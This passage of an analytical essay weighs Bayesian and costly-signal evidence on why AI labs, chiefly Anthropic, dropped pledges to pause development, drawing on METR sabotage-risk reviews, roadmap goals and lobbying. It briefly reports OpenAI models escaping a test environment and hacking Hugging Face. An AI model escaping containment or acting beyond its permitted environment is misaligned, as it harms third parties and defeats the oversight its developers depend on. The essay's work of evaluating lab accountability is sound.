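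Pooling people helps reach the minimum total movement of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin suggest. A and B together contribute 0.13 over the two events, so about 23 such pairs would be enough. But all 46 people would be reacting to the same two decisions, and a surprising event moves everyone's beliefs at once. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for such shared reactions in their statistics, but they had hundreds of events, and AI companies revise their safety frameworks far less often.

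The test also misses some of the errors that matter most here. It cannot detect a mistaken update from exactly 0.5, because the first bracket is then zero. It rarely detects a wrong prior if the person reasoned well from it, and someone who ignores part of the news can still pass. A steady drift towards a preferred answer is easier to find by averaging people's changes of belief directly. This requires knowing which answer they prefer, which is usually clear for prominent supporters and critics of a lab.

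### An unfamiliar kind of event

The last test uses Benoît and Dubra's prediction that unfamiliar evidence will not split people into the same camps as before. They call evidence unfamiliar if its meaning depends on a background matter that is independent of the one that gave the earlier evidence its meaning.

Suppose a lab lets one of its AI systems decide which safety experiments to run. Whether this reflects well on the lab depends largely on how good the system's judgment is, and people's views on that may have little to do with whether they think restraint by a single lab works. A researcher would group observers by their earlier trust in the lab and measure the share of each group that gained trust after the decision. If the share is about the same in every group, different background beliefs are a good explanation of the earlier splits. If the share rises steadily with earlier trust,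 bias becomes more likely.

This test comes last because a researcher can easily misjudge what is unfamiliar. Someone who distrusts AI companies probably also distrusts their systems' judgment, and may have good reasons for both. People also get their opinions on many subjects from the same few sources, so even a new event can divide them along the old lines once their favourite commentators have written about it. Collecting reactions in the first hour, before those commentaries appear, would remove part of this problem.

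### Old biases and differences of value

Years ago, A might have settled on R = 0.9 because it made a job at an AI company easier to accept. A would then give coherent numbers, change their mind by the right amount and pass most of these tests. Little and Nunnari think that a bias that affects only the prior does less harm in the long term, because people with different motives will converge as they get more information. This is less reassuring when the question is whether to trust labs, because the evidence is often ambiguous and people disagree about what a trustworthy company's record would look like.

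One could compare observers who have read the same material but stand to gain different things from the answer. If those with shares gave R much higher probabilities, financial motive would be a plausible explanation. But people choose employers partly because of what they already believe, so the comparison would not show whether the motive caused the difference.

No test would settle a difference in values. A and B might come to agree on how likely it is that the lab puts safety first, what restraint achieves and what the lab will do next, yet B could still hold that the lab wronged people who had relied on its pledge, while A thinks that only the consequences matter. Habryka and Karnofsky were close to this in February. A survey limited to whether they approved of the company's conduct would have recorded them as opposed and missed how much they agreed on.

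## Evidence that would show what a lab's decision meant

An observer could pass every one of those tests and still be wrong about the lab. Sceptics may have misjudged honest people even if their numbers are coherent, and some supporters may have trusted the right company despite reasoning badly. Finding out what a safety retreat meant requires evidence about the lab itself.

### Four accounts of a safety retreat

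| Account | Why the lab dropped its pledge | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Honest revision | Staff tried to apply the pledge and found it unworkable, for instance because no test could show whether a model had crossed a threshold | Adopt something that serves the same purpose, and keep to it |
| Futility | Leaders could keep the pledge but think one lab's restraint achieves nothing | Push for rules that bind every lab, and show restraint once rivals do |
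| Commercial pressure | Leaders meant the pledge, but keeping it would now cost too much | Keep the cheap replacements and let the expensive ones slip |
| Empty pledge | Leaders never meant it to bind, and made it to win recruits, customers or lenient regulation | Make new pledges easily and drop them easily |

The belief that lone restraint is futile is easy to confuse with commercial pressure, because competition drives both. If competition eased, leaders who held that belief would slow down along with their rivals, while leaders under commercial pressure would still want the revenue.

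More than one account can be true of the same company. Karnofsky may have rewritten Anthropic's policy because of its flaws while colleagues approved the rewrite because a pause had become too expensive. Leaders under pressure also have a motive to believe that restraint is futile.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Under all four accounts, we would expect the lab to publish a reasonable-sounding explanation. Suppose the probability of publishing one is 0.95 for a lab that revised its policy honestly and 0.90 for a lab that gave in to commercial pressure, because that lab also employs good writers. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so a reader who gave honest revision a 50% chance should raise that to about 51%. More explanations from the same people would add even less.

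In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic could have written this because it sincerely thought restraint futile or because it wanted a respectable reason to avoid a costly pause, so the policy text doesn't show the motive either.

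Statements against a lab's own interest are more informative. In the same document, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic risked very little by making that promise, but it would risk much more by publishing such an admission about a model already on sale.

### Costly signals

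An act reveals something about a lab's motives when it would cost an insincere lab more than a sincere one. Economists call such an act a costly signal. Let $c$ be the commercial cost of the act, $b$ the benefit of being trusted as a result, and $v$ the value that a sincere lab places on the added safety. An insincere lab places no value on it. The act separates the two labs when

$$c-v<b<c$$

Suppose a delay costs $300 million and earns a lab trust worth $150 million. A sincere lab that values the added safety at $200 million gains $350 million in total, so it delays. An insincere lab gains only the $150 million in trust, so it doesn't. But if the lab is about to sell shares and trust is worth $400 million, both kinds of lab delay and an outsider learns nothing about motive. The size of a sacrifice is therefore a poor guide to motive without some idea of what the lab gained, which is why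 the rise in Anthropic's share price after the November delay mattered to sceptics.

A lab's decision to let outsiders inspect its work can be good evidence that its risk assessments are sound, even if the inspection costs little money. Inspection takes some staff time, but the lab risks exposure only if its assessments are misleading.

Williams and Freund point out that a pause under Anthropic's old policy would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptably high and still justifies releasing the model. Whatever Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge to pause, doing so made that signal harder to send.

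### Observations that separate the accounts

The table ranks six kinds of observation from most to least informative, based on a judgment about how differently the four kinds of lab would behave. The last column describes Anthropic's record up to early December 2026.

| Observation | Favours honest revision or futility | Favours commercial pressure or an empty pledge | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal documents and testimony | Staff recorded the pledge's flaws before it became expensive | Leaders discussed lost revenue, or never planned to comply | Mostly hidden |
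| 2. Conduct once rivals match a safeguard | The lab restores its restraint | The lab finds a new reason not to | Not yet tested |
| 3. Lobbying on rules that would bind rivals too | The lab backs strict rules, in private as well as in public | The lab opposes or dilutes them | Mixed |
| 4. Replacement commitments | The lab meets difficult ones on time and lets outsiders check | The lab meets only the easy ones | Mostly met, with one goal partly missed |
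| 5. Money, staff and release dates given up | The lab makes sacrifices that bring it little publicity | The lab makes only those that publicity repays | Real, but of unknown cost |
| 6. Timing | The lab revises the rule long before it would bind | The lab revises it just before | Just before |

### Internal documents and testimony

A memo written before the decision is the best evidence, because its author was not trying to persuade the public. It would support the view that the lab revised its policy honestly if it described teams distorting their tests to stay below a threshold, and the view that the lab gave in to commercial pressure if it compared the revenue lost in a six-month pause with the harm from bad press.

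For now, outsiders must rely on what insiders choose to tell them. Karnofsky wrote in February that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which fits Drake Thomas's recollection that staff could read early discussion of it from January 2025. The early start is slight evidence that the revision was honest, but executives can also foresee an expensive obligation a year ahead.

The people who comment on a lab's decisions are not a random sample. Current employees may hold shares, and people who resigned in protest have their own decision to defend. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at the protest outside its offices on the day its shares were listed, according to Nolan. His departure is stronger evidence than a speech because it required a greater sacrifice, but it shows what one employee concluded, not why the company acted.

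Silence from staff can also be evidence if they are free to speak. Under version 3.0, Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff and promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop people from raising safety concerns. In March 2026, it also published a policy that lets employees ask informally about possible violations. If these protections work, a serious breach is less likely to stay secret.

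### Conduct once rivals match the safeguard

Anyone who drops a pledge because rivals have none should take it up again when the rivals do. Besides its promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards, which does not oblige it to delay anything, Anthropic made two promises of this kind in an appendix to version 3.0:

- If it clearly leads in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
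- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can.

A lab under commercial pressure could avoid the two promises to delay by concluding that their conditions are not met. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead and whether its evidence about competitors is strong. The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. No public evidence indicates that either promise has forced a delay yet.

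The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), however, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited what competitors were doing. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its change. For this third-party review, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Iowa Public Radio reported on it in July 2026 in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

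Four retreats in one industry are good evidence that the cause was not just one company's character. But they hardly show whether the companies retreated because restraint was futile or because of commercial pressure, since all four face the same rivals and investors. They also don't rule out honest revision, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and would have copied any flaws. And if each company commits to slow down only if the others do, all four can keep their word without any of them slowing down.

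The grades also leave the question open, because the panel graded many practices besides the pause pledge. Anthropic received the highest mark for its safety framework, a B−, and a C+ overall, the same overall grade as in the previous edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports that only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. These are reasons to be careful with the grades, but anyone can check the finding about the pledges against the companies' own texts.

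Two upcoming deadlines will provide a small test of whether labs match their rivals' safety measures. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The agreement is voluntary, but a company that misses a deadline its rivals have met can hardly blame them for it.

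### Lobbying for rules that would bind everyone

If a lab thinks only collective restraint works, it should want strict laws for the whole industry. Its private lobbying is a better test of this than its public statements, since a company can praise regulation publicly while lobbying to weaken it.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no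 other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identified several weaknesses:

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least demanding audit.
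- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do, but the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk.

Hashim also found that the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act. A company that wanted no regulation would probably not have written them.

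Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft bill as "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The draft counts somewhat against the futility account. If the old pledge failed because rivals would not follow, the obvious remedy is a law that can stop a dangerous model from any company, and this draft makes that difficult. But Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, and even a lab that wanted strict rules might want a judge to check the officials enforcing them. This explains the court's role better than the lack of any standards for evaluators, although a hostile government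 could also abuse licensing, which might be a reason to leave such standards out.

On 19 October, three days after the leak, Anthropic added two policy goals to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The first was to publish by 15 December a proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access. The second was to publish by 15 January a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it had decided against one. Amodei's November essay called for mandatory risk assessments of internal training runs. All this came after the backlash, so it is weaker evidence of what the company wanted beforehand. The revised bill will be more informative.

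By this test OpenAI currently looks better than one might expect. It backs the FRONTIER Act (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). In August it asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The request came after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI had a reputation to repair, and it proposed a narrow definition of the incidents the law should cover.

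### Whether Anthropic kept its replacement commitments

Anthropic offered roadmap goals and Risk Reports in place of the old pledge. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive on its website, gives the original wording and dates of the goals it has since completed, changed or dropped:

| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic later decided not to set a follow-up goal |
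| Launch ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Finish the first phase of a trial of extreme security practices | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as participants in its reward programme | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training data and test models against Claude's Constitution, which describes how they should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly unmet; retired on 19 October |

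The jailbreak goal has the clearest result. Anthropic's automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while the reward programme had taken weeks or months. On the Constitution goal, Anthropic admitted that it had challenged its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routine checks of its training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

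This is a fairly good record, and Anthropic disclosed the shortfalls itself. But it also graded itself, on goals and dates it chose. It said it postponed the security trial because it had moved resources to other security work, not to products, but outsiders cannot check that. The most demanding goals, which a lab under commercial pressure would be most likely to miss, are still to come. They include comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development by January 2027 and a broad strengthening of security by July.

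The outside reviews are stronger evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a pilot report on sabotage by AI models before version 3.0 of the policy existed, so the new policy did not create the practice of outside review. Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted copy of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly.

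The next review was less favourable. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published the review in May, along with a version updated for planned changes, and at that time expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

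Anthropic acted as a lab with honest motives would when it shared private material with METR, which was free to criticise it, before the policy required a review. But METR's verdict is a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim about risk, so someone who reads the review can trust the company more and still feel less safe.

### Money, staff and release dates

Without Anthropic's original training schedule, outsiders cannot tell how much its November delay set the company back. They also don't know what the transferred staff would otherwise have produced. An unannounced delay would be a better signal than one the chief executive explains in an essay, but outsiders would seldom hear of it.

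How long a sacrifice lasts is also evidence of a lab's motive. Nolan reports that some of the transferred staff will work on safety indefinitely. If they are still doing that work in a year, when fewer people are watching, publicity becomes a less likely motive for the transfer.

### Timing

Version 3.0 arrived two weeks after Anthropic admitted that it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Earlier changes show a similar pattern. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard by excluding more insiders from the threats the standard had to cover. That month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4 as it released its most capable model. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late,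 Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

We would expect this pattern if a lab gave in to commercial pressure or never meant its pledge. But we would also expect some of it if the lab were revising its rules honestly, because people often discover that a rule is badly designed when they first try to apply it. The February case is also less damning than its date suggests, because Anthropic had already done part of what the old rule would have required. It had promised to write sabotage reports for its more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 before the rewrite.

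### Combining two pieces of evidence

The probabilities below are illustrative. The first row gives the probability that a lab's retreat from a rule comes just before the rule would have constrained it. The second gives the probability that the lab voluntarily invites an outside review and the reviewer publishes a critical verdict.

| | Honest revision | Futility | Commercial pressure | Empty pledge |
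|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late retreat | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Voluntary review, critical verdict | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both, if independent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the account, starting from 0.25 each | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The late retreat has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, for honest revision against commercial pressure, and the review has a ratio of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If the two items are independent under each account, the ratios multiply to 1.25. Evidence this mixed leaves most people close to where they started. A sceptic who began at 4 to 1 in favour of commercial pressure, for example, would end at 3.2 to 1. If this sceptic also thought the draft bill twice as likely under commercial pressure as under honest revision, the combined ratio would drop to about 0.63 and the odds would rise to 6.4 to 1.

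Multiplying ratios is a mistake when one piece of evidence makes another more likely. Three reviews by METR at 2.5 each would give a ratio of almost 16, but a lab that has agreed to one review will probably agree to the next, so the later ones add much less. Critics' opinions can also be linked. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven experts behind the July grades, founded the advocacy group Encode, whose general counsel said the draft bill made him "viscerally angry". The two judged different events, but their opinions of Anthropic are not fully independent.

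### What outsiders cannot see, and who could show them

The most useful missing evidence is a dated record of what the lab planned before it decided. This includes its training schedule, forecasts of when models would cross each threshold, and estimates of what a pause would cost. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the unredacted Roadmap, but the public cannot.

Current law requires labs to disclose little of this evidence. According to Constantin, the July escape of OpenAI's models triggered none of the disclosure rules in Senate Bill 53, and OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. A proposed amendment would extend the law to models still in training or testing. A licensing system like the one in the FRONTIER Act would make evaluators' reports easier to trust, and stronger whistleblower protection would produce more testimony. Silence from Meta's former staff is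 hard to interpret because the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, for which the Future of Life Institute criticised it.

Amodei has proposed that evaluators work inside labs with access like an employee's, which could let them see plans as staff make them. The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire might also see these plans, but Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing their work. Most audits would check whether a lab followed its rules, not why it changed them. The best evidence of motives would be internal messages that a court or a congressional committee forced the company to hand over. A training schedule is much easier to check than motives. An auditor who had seen Anthropic's schedule in September could say whether the company delayed anything in November.
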